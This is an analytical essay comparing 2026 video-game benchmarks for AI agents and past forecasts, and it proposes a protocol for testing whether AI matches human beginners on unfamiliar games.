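*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has only 34 games, all of which run in a browser. It divides them into runners, arcade games, platformers, puzzles and simulations. The games include Pac-Man, Minesweeper, 2048 and Temple Run 2, so every model's training data probably contains instructions for playing some of them.

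A small sample of games can be enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Varghese and colleagues drew random samples from their itch.io games and compared the resulting rankings of 14 models with the ranking on the full set. The typical rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.846 with 50 games and 0.937 with 200. Identifying the best model is much harder, since the overall winner came first in 49.0% of the 50-game samples and 87.5% of the 2,000-game samples. A narrow lead on a benchmark of 34 or 100 games is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

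### Two minutes against a first-time player

The human baseline in AI GameStore is close to the one in Scott Alexander's definition. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online, and each played ten randomly assigned games once, for 120 seconds per game. That is an average of ten or eleven people per game. The team set the median human score in each game to 100.

The models also got 120 seconds of game time, but the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Two minutes of play therefore took 120 calls to the model, and many models needed at least 20 minutes.

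The best of the seven models scored 8.5% of the human median in the main results, though the appendix lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first, with 8.26%. In 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others they scored 10–30%, and in a handful of easy ones they beat the median. They did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters, so slow reactions can't explain much of the shortfall. They did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules.

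All seven models date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since become very good at working out hidden rules in ARC-AGI-3, so today's best models would probably score far above 8.5%.

Two minutes of play is enough to compare how agents and people handle a new game, but much too short to show whether they improve over hours. A median baseline is also stricter than it may seem, since about half the human players score below it. An agent that scores 90% of the median would fail a strict "human level" test in that game even though it outscored many of the people who played.

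### Who or what keeps score

AI GameStore uses the score in each game, which is easy to obtain when the team wrote the game. GameWorld reads facts such as a character's position or the number of coins directly from the running program. Each of its 170 tasks has a numerical target. If the target is ten coins and the agent collects seven, the attempt counts as a failure but earns 0.7 for progress. No person or model has to judge what happened, so the same play always gets the same score.

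GameWorld's prompt gives the model the rules and controls of each game, which removes much of what a beginner has to discover. The model can either press keys and move the mouse itself or choose named actions such as "jump", which the software translates into key presses. Either way, each response may contain only one command.

Ouyang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and control method in April 2026 and concluded that even the best was far from human ability. A trader on Manifold quoted 21% for the best model and 84% for people. Those figures are second-hand, and it is unclear whether they are success rates or average progress, which would mean quite different things.

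*AutoPILOT* reports that by November, GPT-6.1 Sol was completing over 80% of the tasks with the game paused. But AutoPILOT lets the model write programs that keep pressing keys, whereas GameWorld's original rules forbid packing several decisions into one response. The rise since April therefore reflects both a newer model and a more permissive harness. GameWorld's tasks now leave little room to measure further progress in paused play.

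PlaySuite can't use either scoring method, because its thousands of games have no common score and store their data in different ways. Varghese and colleagues instead record each session and have a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, watch the video at one frame per second. It reports specific events, and fixed rules turn these into a level:

| Level | What the video must show |
|---|---|
| 0, none | None of the events below |
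| 1, minimal | The game responds to the player, with at least two different interactions |
| 2, partial | A new area, or a rising score or resource count |
| 3, substantial | A completed objective, or both a new area and a rising score |
| 4, completed | A victory screen or the end of the game |

On 60 test videos, the model's rating was within one level of an individual person's in 90.4% of comparisons, while two people's ratings were that close in 93.0%. This is encouraging for such a cheap method, but the test is lenient because most runs in the benchmark end at level 0 or 1. A judge could constantly confuse those two levels and still count as within one level.

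The benchmark covers 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most are small. Gemma-4-26B had the highest average, 1.02 on the itch.io games and 1.37 on the PyWeek games, when it was given a record of its last three steps. Without that record, Qwen3-Omni led, reaching level 2 or higher in 19.5% of its itch.io runs. Strangely, the record lowered the average across all the models.

PlaySuite has no human score, which makes 1.02 hard to interpret. Each session lasts about five minutes of game time. Few people could finish most games that quickly, so a human average would probably be well below 4.

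The scoring rules may also explain why models averaged 0.858 in strategy games and 0.893 in simulations, but only 0.606 in puzzles and 0.544 in adventure games. A rising resource count is enough for level 2, and in many management games resources rise with very little help from the player, so the high scores don't show that the models are good at strategy.

### Freezing the game

*AutoPILOT* notes that most game agents and many benchmarks pause the game while the model thinks. The score then depends on the quality of the decisions, not their speed.

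Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured how much this matters. They had coding agents build 100 minigames that can run at normal speed, in slow motion or with pauses. In one of them, the player has to enter a code by clicking on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same tasks under several conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9.0% |
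| Normal speed, with permission to write and run code | 31.0% |
| 64 times slower | 57.0% |
| Paused while the model decides | 75.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.0% at normal speed. These figures don't predict how either model would do in ordinary games, because the minigames were at their hardest setting and other agents had checked them for ways to avoid acting in real time. But the rise from 9.0% to 75.0% on identical tasks shows that Astra could usually work out what to do but couldn't do it in time. Raising Astra's reasoning setting from the lowest tested to the highest increased its score from 58.0% to 66.0% on versions of the tasks that don't require real-time play, but only from 8.0% to 9.0% on the live ones.

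Being allowed to write code helped much more. In the keyboard game, Astra wrote a script that found the moving keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. A forecaster has to decide whether this counts as playing. The script resembles the aimbot that worried traders on Manifold, except that Astra wrote it during the test.

For weaker models, finer control makes much less difference. PlaySuite normally allows one decision every three seconds of game time. Varghese and colleagues repeated the PyWeek games at three decisions a second, which gave the models nine times as many chances to correct themselves, but the average level rose only from 0.862 to 0.926. The game stopped for every decision in both versions, so the models' thinking speed did not affect the result. The small gain suggests that they mostly failed for other reasons. In the recordings, they misread the screen,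 clicked in the wrong place and repeated a key that did nothing.

A temporary slowdown on a company's servers can lower its model's score in a live test. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this with a "token clock", which moves the game forward by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. If 50 tokens count as one second, a 200-token thought takes four seconds of game time, whatever computer the model runs on. This makes results repeatable but removes the advantage of a model that produces tokens faster, so real time is the better test for an agent that has to play ordinary games.

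### Missions from one commercial game

Agents that do well in minigames may still struggle with the tasks of a big commercial game. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Grand Theft Auto V, an open-world crime game from 2013. The team divided 75 of its story missions into shorter stages and built 150 tasks from them. Of these, 103 run in a simpler 3D city that the team built for a web browser, and the other 47 are shooting tasks that use images from the game. None of the tasks run inside the game itself.

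GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 70.9% of the tasks with a harness that summarises its history when it grows too long. Three people who had already finished Grand Theft Auto V averaged 89.8% on their first attempts at the same tasks. The averages hide very large differences between kinds of task:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100.0% | 100.0% |
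| Driving to a destination | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Escaping from pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying | 8.3% | 45.8% |

The flying result is especially relevant because flight simulators are among Alexander's examples. Astra succeeded in two of 24 attempts. In one typical failure, a GPT model reached the runway but was falling too fast and raised the nose too late. But the experienced players also failed more than half the time, so an agent might match a beginner in a flight simulator fairly soon.

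The software paused the 3D tasks while the models were thinking. When Chen and colleagues let the game keep running, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on these tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It still completed every walking and indoor task, but it failed almost all the tasks that required it to keep up with events. Its success rate fell to zero in following a target, stopping a vehicle and escaping from pursuers. On average, about 14 seconds of game time passed per decision, so the target had often gone before the agent acted.

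Chen and colleagues also tested one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 tasks in the real game, and it completed 15%. Its category scores imply a success rate of about 25% on the 3D tasks in the rebuilt city. The two sets contain different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the real game is harder. Training on 50 generated walking routes in the rebuilt city raised the model's success rate in the real game to 23%. This suggests that practice in a copy can carry over to the real game, although chance could account for some of the gain, which was eight tasks out of 100.

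### Older suites and games in text

Five smaller suites preceded most of this work. BALROG, from November 2024, has 48 tasks in six games, and Ouyang and colleagues note that models do worse on it when they receive images. VideoGameBench, from May 2025, uses 23 titles and keeps the game running, except in a "Lite" version that pauses. GVGAI-LLM, from August 2025, comes from a team that includes Julian Togelius and revives the simple arcade games of the GVGAI competition to test language models. LMGame-Bench, with six games, and Orak, with twelve, appeared at a conference in 2026. Both rely heavily on text, and Orak converts each game's state into words for the model. All five suites predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their original results don't show which model would lead now.

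Converting a game into text removes much of the difficulty. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested models on 35 games, with the complete rules supplied in the formal Game Description Language. In one task, the model was given the current position and a move and had to write out the next position. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every detail right in over 95% of cases, but it reached only 7.5% of the human median in AI GameStore.

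These results are consistent with each other. In the text experiment, the model knew every rule and the exact position of every piece, and it didn't have to choose a good move. In AI GameStore, it had to recognise the objects on the screen, learn how they behave and press keys for the right length of time. Success in the text experiment shows that a model can apply rules it has been given, which helps with planning but is only one part of playing an unfamiliar video game.

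Board-game leagues leave out even more. In these, models play one another at games such as chess, and organisers usually rank them by Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A model rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 0.76 per game, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings are relative to the other players in the league, so they don't change if every model improves by the same amount, and they don't show how the models compare with a human beginner. Every model has also read about chess, so the ratings don't show how any of them would handle a game it hasn't seen.

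### One number for many games

Combining the results is the last choice, and it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose agent A reaches 300% of human level in two games and 10% in the other eight. Its average is

(2 × 300 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 68%

which looks like an agent about two-thirds as good as a person. But it reaches human level in only two games out of ten. Agent B reaches 100% in six games and 5% in four. Its average is lower, at 62%, although it reaches human level in three times as many games:

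| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 68% | 62% |
| Average with each game capped at 100% | 28% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 20% | 30% |
| Median game | 10% | 100% |
| Games at human level | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A leads only on the plain average. Under the usual reading of Alexander's "over 50% of the time", passing depends on how many games a system plays at the required level, and only B would pass.

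AI GameStore uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. This keeps a few huge scores from dominating, but a single zero would make the whole result zero. Ying and colleagues therefore count every score below 1% of the human median as 1%. That floor has a large effect when a model gets nowhere in a third of the games. Take an agent that scores nothing in 35 games and 27% in the other 65:

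1^0.35 × 27^0.65 ≈ 8.5

This is close to what the best model scored. With a floor of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same play would score about 3.8%. The ordinary average would be about 18%. The real models were hopeless in some games and merely poor in most of the others, but a reader who sees only "8.5% of human level" could easily think they were equally terrible at all of them.

AI GameStore's scores also differ from the human-normalised scores used for Atari, because Ying and colleagues divide by the human median without first subtracting the score from random play. An agent that presses keys at random therefore gets some credit in a game that awards points just for staying alive.

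### Comparing scores over time

It would be tempting to line up the year's results, from 8.5% in February to over 80% in November, and call it a trend. But the first figure is a share of the median human score in rebuilt mobile games, and the second is a share of completed tasks in browser games with the rules supplied. A fair comparison over time needs the same games, harness, clock and method of scoring:

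| Benchmark | Best result | Human result | What a later test must keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore, February 2026 | 8.5% of the human median | 100%, by definition | The original 100 games and the one-second pauses |
| GameWorld, April 2026 | Over 80% of tasks, in November | 84%, second-hand | The one-command rule, or the same newer harness |
| PlaySuite, October 2026 | 1.02 out of 4 on itch.io games | None | The judging model and the number of decisions a second |
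| GTAGym, November 2026 | 70.9% of tasks | 89.8% | The harness and the pauses |

GameWorld is the easiest of these benchmarks to repeat, because its scores come directly from the game and Ouyang and colleagues found little variation when they ran the full benchmark again. Running a new model in the original harness would allow a clean comparison with the April results. AI GameStore would also allow one if its developers keep the first 100 games separate from those they plan to add.

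PlaySuite's scores depend on which model does the judging. In its validation test, four candidate judges came within one level of human ratings in 77.3% to 91.6% of comparisons, so switching judges could look like progress. A simple remedy is to have the new judge rate the old recordings too. In GTAGym, the harness alone changed the six models' overall scores by 0.9 to 10.0 percentage points.

Keeping everything else the same doesn't control for what the models have practised. Game2Player's training, for example, greatly raised one model's progress on GameWorld without using GameWorld's tasks. The model did get better at browser games, and its scores before and after training can be fairly compared. But as more developers train on similar games, a rising GameWorld score will become weaker evidence that a model can handle a strategy game or a flight simulator it has never practised.

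## Published forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Benchmark scores measure what agents can do now, but estimating a probability for 2028 also requires judging how fast they will improve. Traders on Manifold, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, surveyed AI researchers and a few individual writers have published forecasts about game playing. Most predate the strongest results of 2026, and those whose deadlines have passed have a mixed record.

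### The Manifold price since 2025

Scott Alexander published the predictions behind the Manifold question in February 2023, as part of what Astral Codex Ten calls "some vague thoughts" about the next five years. He gave 10% to the version without practice. Manifold traders were far more optimistic in January 2025, but the price has fallen since then:

| Date | Price | Traders | Price if only time had passed |
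|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 65% | 396 | 65% |
| May 2025 | 60% | 463 | 60% |
| August 2025 | 59% | 460 | 56% |
| December 2025 | 57% | 468 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 51% | 539 | 47% |
| April 2026 | 47% | 551 | 45% |
| June 2026 | 43% | 553 | 42% |

A falling price doesn't have to mean bad news, because less time is left for a system to appear. The last column estimates how much of the fall this explains. In January 2025, the deadline of 1 January 2028 was about three years away. A 65% chance over three years is the same as a chance of about 30% in each year, since 0.705³ ≈ 0.35. With *t* years left and no success so far, the chance is

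1 − 0.705^t

On 10 June 2026, *t* was 1.56, which gives 42%. The actual price was 43%, so traders seem to have treated the intervening news as roughly neutral. The calculation assumes that success is equally likely in every year. If traders always expected success to come close to the deadline, the price should have fallen less, and some of the fall reflects disappointment.

The June figure comes from *Markets by Scott Alexander*, a list of Alexander's questions. It predates the results of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, as well as Lumine 2's long story runs, so it doesn't reflect traders' reactions to them.

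Traders on this question bet only play money, called mana, although the listing shows the amount traded as $464K. They lose no real money when they are wrong, and the price can rise because some traders have more mana to spend. In a 2025 Manifold discussion, one trader guessed that the price had gone up because AI optimists had won a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad and were "flush with cash".

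A separate market on Alexander's easier version, in which the AI may practise against itself, stood at 65% in June 2026, with 257 traders. An AI that meets the harder version would almost certainly meet the easier one too, so the two prices imply about a 66% chance (43/65) that, if an AI can reach human level with practice, one can also do so without it. Alexander's own figures imply only 40% (10/25). Traders are therefore more optimistic than he was about AI in general and about the step from learning with unlimited practice to learning quickly.

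### The traders' reasons

Optimists mostly point to the low standard, since an AI has to match only an amateur, and only in more than half of the games. One trader expected the solution to be a model trained by reinforcement learning on a few thousand video games, because games provide the concrete rewards this training needs. Another argued in early 2026 that a small, fast successor to Claude Haiku could do it, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could arguably already match amateurs if reaction time didn't matter. That assessment seems too generous, because Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March on ARC-AGI-3, where nothing moves until the player acts.

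Manifold traders also disagreed about how to judge existing demonstrations. One thought Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, qualified in the online game RuneScape after a developer connected it to the game, apparently in a few days. Another replied that it was carrying out small tasks from its user, and wanted to see it complete a whole questline. Claude could manage much of RollerCoaster Tycoon, a theme-park simulation, but a sceptic pointed out that it had a specially made interface and still failed at simple spatial reasoning.

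The sceptics' main objection is speed. One of them calculated in 2025 that language models were about a hundred times too slow for a shooter. Players must respond within about 300 milliseconds in a shooter, while Claude and Gemini took tens of seconds per move in Pokémon. An optimist answered that the model could recognise the type of game from its opening scene, start a standard shooter bot and improve the bot's code while it played. The sceptic doubted that any model could write such a program in the time a game takes to load.

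Later results partly support both of them. Lumine 2 sends a new batch of inputs every 200 milliseconds, so a specially trained agent can be fast enough. GPT-6 Astra did much better in live minigames when it could write code, but still failed more than two-thirds of them.

The three Claude Opus 4.6 agents that run the account Calibrated Ghosts put the chance at 30–40%. They stressed AI's slow reactions, the need for it to improve at close to a human's rate, and the limit of a few days for connecting it to a game. They also thought SIMA 2 did well on unseen games partly because those games resembled the ones it was trained on.

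Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI in general will progress, so traders can bet on opposite sides even when they accept the same description of the task. One trader listed StarCraft, Quake and two difficult puzzle games, and said that playing any of them at human level without training would be "essentially the strong form of AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Another trader agreed, but had just bought 750 mana's worth of "yes".

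### Forecasts on narrower targets

Metaculus users submit probabilities and the site scores them afterwards. For a question about a date, the site combines the forecasts into a median, the date by which users think success is as likely as not. Its forecasts on games became more cautious during 2025:

| Question | Earlier median | Median in November 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI win Portal 2 on its first run? | September 2028 (in June 2025) | May 2029 | 18 |
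| When will AI learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes? | June 2025 (in March 2025) | April 2026 | 62 |
| When will AI reach the main ending of The Talos Principle without being told to? | December 2033 (in October 2025) | July 2036 | 7 |
| What will the best average score on part of VideoGameBench be at the start of 2028? | 64.2% (in August 2025) | 48.5% | 40 |

Some of these forecasts come from very few people. Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) had 17 forecasters in June 2025. By October it had 18, and the median had moved from September 2028 to July 2029, before dropping back to May 2029. With so few forecasters, a couple of people can move the median by months. In November, the middle half of the probability still ran from April 2027 to October 2032.

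Those forecasts were also made before Astra's run through the original Portal in September 2026. Astra had help from a frozen clock and exact position data, so its run doesn't establish when an AI will win the sequel. But it shows that a general-purpose model can solve this kind of spatial puzzle, which should move the median forecast earlier.

The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* concerns fast learning on an Atari game in which MuZero scored zero after 20 billion frames. The AI is allowed thirty minutes of practice, a quarter of what the human tester had on each Atari game. In March 2025, the median forecast was June 2025. A quarter of the probability was still on dates before July 2024, although the question remained open, so some forecasters had evidently not updated their answers. June 2025 passed without a success, and by November the median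 had moved to 2026.

The Talos Principle and Portal are both first-person puzzle games, but the forecast date for The Talos Principle, 2036, is much later, probably largely because the AI must not be told which ending to aim for. ARC-AGI-3 has since tested whether AI can discover unstated goals, and the best models' scores rose from near zero to near perfect in 2026. That is a good reason to think 2036 is too late, though the goals in those small grid games are much easier to find than an ending many hours into a story.

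Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset* (2025) always referred to the start of 2028, so a missed date can't explain the lower forecast for VideoGameBench. Either its users had become less optimistic about how well models would play by then, or more cautious users had joined. The forecast also covered a very wide range, with the middle half of the probability running from 23.5% to 80.4% in November.

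A public bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, covers something closer to Alexander's question. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for AI to perform by that date. One is to learn nearly any unfamiliar game within minutes or hours, well enough to solve new puzzles in its world. "Nearly any" is stricter than Alexander's "over 50%", but the developers may spend about ten person-weeks and a million dollars of computing on each task.

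Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. He pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance. That figure is weak evidence about the game task, because the list also includes a Nobel-calibre discovery and an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so Brundage could lose even if AI could learn nearly every new game.

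### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and put the same questions to a mostly new group in 2022. In 2023, Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked which of the 32 milestones AI had reached. These are the main ones about playing games:

| Milestone | Median in 2016 survey | Median in 2022 survey | Alexander's grade in 2023 |
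|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not met |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | 2027 | Not met |
| Beat the best Atari players without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
| Play a random game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not met |

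By these grades, the 2016 group was right about poker but too optimistic about the other three game milestones whose forecast dates had passed. Across all kinds of task, six milestones arrived earlier than the group expected and six arrived later.

The last row of the table, the random game, is closest to the Manifold question. In both 2016 and 2022, the researchers expected success in ten years, so the predicted date moved back six years. For the typical milestone, it moved back three. Alexander compares the unchanged ten-year forecast with Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. People may choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year is.

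Alexander found a very different pattern in the 2022 survey, where nine milestones arrived early and none late, though none could have been late by 2023 because the survey's earliest median was 2024. Eight milestones arrived when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance, which is stronger evidence of pessimism. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 should have arrived that early. Most of the early milestones involved language or code. One exception was poker, which the researchers expected in 2027 although an AI had already beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019.

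### Atari and StarCraft depend on the wording

How the Atari forecast turned out is open to dispute. Grace concluded in April 2020 that AI had more likely than not reached this milestone, because Agent57 had just beaten the human baseline in all 57 benchmark games. The median researcher in 2016 had given the milestone a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, so if Grace is right, it arrived about six years before the 50% date.

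Much of the conflict with Alexander's table comes from two differences in wording. The original question was about beating professional game testers, who Grace doubts were top players, while Alexander's short version refers to "the best human Atari players". The survey also counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, even if none had tried. This matters because Agent57 had played only the 57 benchmark games, while the question covered "all Atari games".

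The forecast itself was also unreliable. Only 19 people gave a year for the 10% chance, and 20 answered a differently worded version. Both groups put the chance at 50% after ten years, but one put it at 90% after 15 years and the other at only 60% after 20. The exact size of the error therefore means little, but Grace's conclusion that the forecast was too cautious is reasonable, since the question didn't limit how much an agent could practise.

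The same thing happened with StarCraft. In 2018, Alexander gave a 70% chance that an AI would beat "a top human player" by 2023, and Astral Codex Ten marks the prediction as correct. Later in 2023, he marked the survey's milestone about "the best human Starcraft players" as unmet. Both grades are defensible because AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league but did not clearly surpass the game's champions.

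### Forecasts about unfamiliar games

In 2022, a forecaster predicted that by the end of 2023 an AI would be able to play a randomly selected Steam game and earn at least one achievement most of the time. An achievement is a small award for reaching a set point in a game, so this was an easier target than matching an amateur player. The forecaster gave the prediction an F in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), judging that this still didn't seem fully possible at the end of 2025, although AI "might be getting pretty close". The forecaster had expected AI to advance faster after 2022 than it did.

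Manifold also had a question with an earlier deadline than Alexander's, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*. To qualify, an AI had to reach human level in one new type of game, after an hour in that game, before 2026. An AI that had trained on platformers could qualify with its first shooter. The market's probability was 39% in April 2025, with 52 traders, and 26% by July, with 56.

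SIMA 2 and Lumine were plausible candidates by the deadline, but neither clearly succeeded. SIMA 2 only approached beginner level in a survival game, a genre its training had included. Lumine played a turn-based game that was new to it mainly in its combat. The question's creator planned to have three people who knew the game decide any unclear case, and both of these would have been hard to decide.

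### Two predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose remark about learning a new type of game inspired that Manifold question, published her own predictions in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and about a 20% chance that one would win Slay the Spire 2 roughly as often as a top player. Both predictions were for a model with no special training on the game and only a generic harness.

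In August she judged that AI had met the Pokémon prediction but not the one about Slay the Spire 2. Planned Obsolescence bases the Pokémon judgement on the runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and says Fable's 50 hours were probably not far from what a child would need. The judgement is reasonable if the standard is finishing the game. It is less certain if speed counts, since Opus 4.7 took months and Hu estimates that a human playthrough takes about 25 hours.

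In August, Cotra described the Slay the Spire target as the level a top player reaches after 50 hours of play. Her January description was harder to meet because it didn't limit the human's experience, but the agents were still far below the easier target.

Cotra would have switched to a newer game if models had trained on guides to Slay the Spire 2, but she set no such condition for Pokémon. The Pokémon prediction, which is the one AI met, therefore allowed models to use memorised knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games.

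Cotra made ten such predictions, covering games, mathematics, video and other work, and concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. She considered game playing only "a bit ahead" of her expectations and mathematics well ahead. By contrast, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast for 2025. She also warned that she chose the 2026 tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

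### Why named games fall first

Suppose an AI can reach the required standard in three games out of ten. If each game has its own forecast, three forecasts have already come true. A forecast that an AI will reach the standard in most of the ten games will come true only when it succeeds in at least three more, and by then developers will have announced several successes in individual games.

Developers can also prepare for a named game by building a harness around its menus, collecting recordings or retrying until one run succeeds. NYU notes that most of the best-known successes in game AI came from systems finely tuned to one game. Developers can't prepare this way for a game chosen at random. Testing an AI on random games also requires someone to choose a fair sample, connect the AI to every game in it and recruit human beginners for comparison. A Pokémon fan can stream a single run, but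 few people have a reason to pay for this kind of test, so an AI might be able to meet Alexander's definition for some time before anyone shows it.

Angry Birds is an exception, because naming a game doesn't help if the standard is the best human in the world and no large laboratory cares enough to try. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2023. The 2022 group expected this milestone sooner than any other, but it still hadn't happened when Alexander wrote his review. In autumn 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was January 2026.

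### Is there a consistent bias?

Forecasters were too cautious about Atari with unlimited practice, and probably about Pokémon. They were too optimistic about beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes, about random Steam games, and about learning Montezuma's Revenge in half an hour. Mostly, they underestimated what AI could do in a known game with enough practice or prior knowledge, and were too optimistic about how soon it would learn a game quickly. Angry Birds is an exception, and with so few cases the pattern could be chance.

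Earlier forecasts were too optimistic about fast learning, but that pattern may have ended in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar games in far fewer actions than ARC Prize had expected.

There is therefore no simple way to correct the Manifold price for past errors. The failed forecasts about random games and fast learning are the most similar to Alexander's question, and they suggest a probability below 43%. But their deadlines all passed before the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results, which are a good reason to go higher.

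## How to test whether broad game competence has arrived

Nobody has yet tested an AI against human beginners on a random selection of new video games, with the same amount of time for both. Most of what this test needs already exists. Varghese and colleagues run one harness across thousands of games, Ying and colleagues recruited first-time players, and ARC Prize keeps many of its games private. The hardest decisions are which games to include and what counts as playing "as well as a beginner", because these choices can determine the result before anyone starts playing.

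### Drawing the games

Steam is the obvious catalogue of PC games, but a straight random draw from it would make a strange test. VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month failed to hit 10 concurrent players* (2026) reports that Steam added 11,127 games, demos and add-ons in one month, and that only 1,925 of them ever had ten people playing at once. A draw of 50 would include on average

50 × 1,925 / 11,127 ≈ 8.7

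releases with even that small an audience. Many of the others are close copies of each other. GamesRadar+'s *Steam in 2026* (2026) mentions a company that brings out another jokey co-operative game every three or four days. Ten near-identical climbing games test one skill ten times.

A minimum audience would remove most of these. Varghese and colleagues required at least five user ratings and an average above 3 out of 5, and a minimum of ten simultaneous players would work similarly on Steam. Excluding games made with AI would work less well because it would also remove major titles. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it, but Steam's slop problem is obvious* (2026) counts AI disclosures on over 41% of the 29,554 games that had come out on Steam in 2026, including Crimson Desert.

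The popular games are also unevenly spread across genres. GamesRadar+ found that the week's top releases included many roguelikes, job simulators, horror games and "incremental" games, in which the player mostly tries to increase numbers, but few real-time strategy games. A random draw from such a list might contain no strategy game or flight simulator, although Alexander's definition mentions both. The organisers should therefore draw five games at random from each genre. PlaySuite has nine genres (action, adventure, puzzle, shooter, simulation, survival, strategy, fighting and racing), and adding role-playing games makes ten, for a sample of 50. One of the simulation places should be reserved for a flight simulator, because the draw could still miss them.

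The organisers should publish these rules first and take their random numbers from a public source, such as a future lottery draw, so that nobody can redraw until the sample looks favourable. Next, a program that presses buttons at random should play every game. If it does as well as the beginners in a game, scores in that game can't be used to tell skill from luck, and the next game on the list should replace it. This would remove incremental games in which the numbers rise whatever the player does.

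### Keeping the games unfamiliar

An earlier car-racing competition shows why developers must not know the test games. According to *General Video Game AI* (2018), the entrants' cars became faster, but their software relied increasingly on engineering specific to that game. The GVGAI competition therefore kept its games secret from entrants.

Release dates can provide the same protection. The developers hand over the finished agent and its harness on a fixed day, and the organisers draw only from games that come out afterwards. But studios often publish parts of a game long before its release. Steam's October 2026 showcase had a record 7,300 demos, according to VGC. The organisers would have to exclude any game that had a public demo or early-access version before the handover, and turn off web search during play. Sequels could stay, with their results shown separately, since a model's training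 data on earlier games in a series also covers a good deal of what is in the next one.

### Screen, sound and a running clock

The agent should get the same picture and sound as a person, and send ordinary keyboard, mouse or gamepad inputs. Sound can reveal things the picture doesn't show, such as footsteps behind the player. The game should run at normal speed, even while the agent thinks. The wording on Manifold doesn't explicitly require this, so the organisers could repeat the test with pauses and publish both results.

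Luo and colleagues recommend separating what the game or workflow supplies from what the AI must do itself. Using one fixed harness keeps that division the same across all 50 games. The Manifold question gives programmers a few days to connect the AI to the game, so a short settings file for each game seems fair if it contains only things like window size and key assignments. Maps, enemy coordinates and hints would give the AI information it should work out itself. PlaySuite sensibly includes the controls in the prompt if the game's documentation does, and otherwise leaves the model to experiment. The human players should get the same documentation.

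An agent might write itself an aiming program during play. The organisers could allow this as long as the clock keeps running, but they should record which games it affected, because some forecasters won't count successes in those games.

### What counts as matching a beginner

For each game, the organisers recruit 12 people who play video games regularly but have never played this one or an earlier game in its series. They also record each person's experience with the genre, which could matter a lot in a shooter.

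*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports experiments on beginners at a similar scale, with hundreds of participants and 121 strategic board games that were variations on familiar types such as tic-tac-toe. Participants judged games before playing them, chose moves in their first match against another first-time player, and predicted what other beginners would do. Video games also require reflexes and last much longer, so differences between beginners will probably be larger.

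People don't rate progress very consistently when they use one scale for all games. When six people rated 60 PlaySuite recordings on its five levels of progress, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.624, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It is better for someone who has finished the game to list its milestones before the test. Two people can then count the milestones reached in each recording without knowing whether a person or an agent was playing.

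The pass mark must be set carefully, because ordinary beginners could easily fail a test of beginner-level play. If passing a game means doing at least as well as half of the 12 beginners, a thirteenth beginner recruited in the same way would pass only 7 times in 13, or 54% of the time, ignoring ties. If a new beginner took the test in each of the 50 games, about 27 of them would pass.

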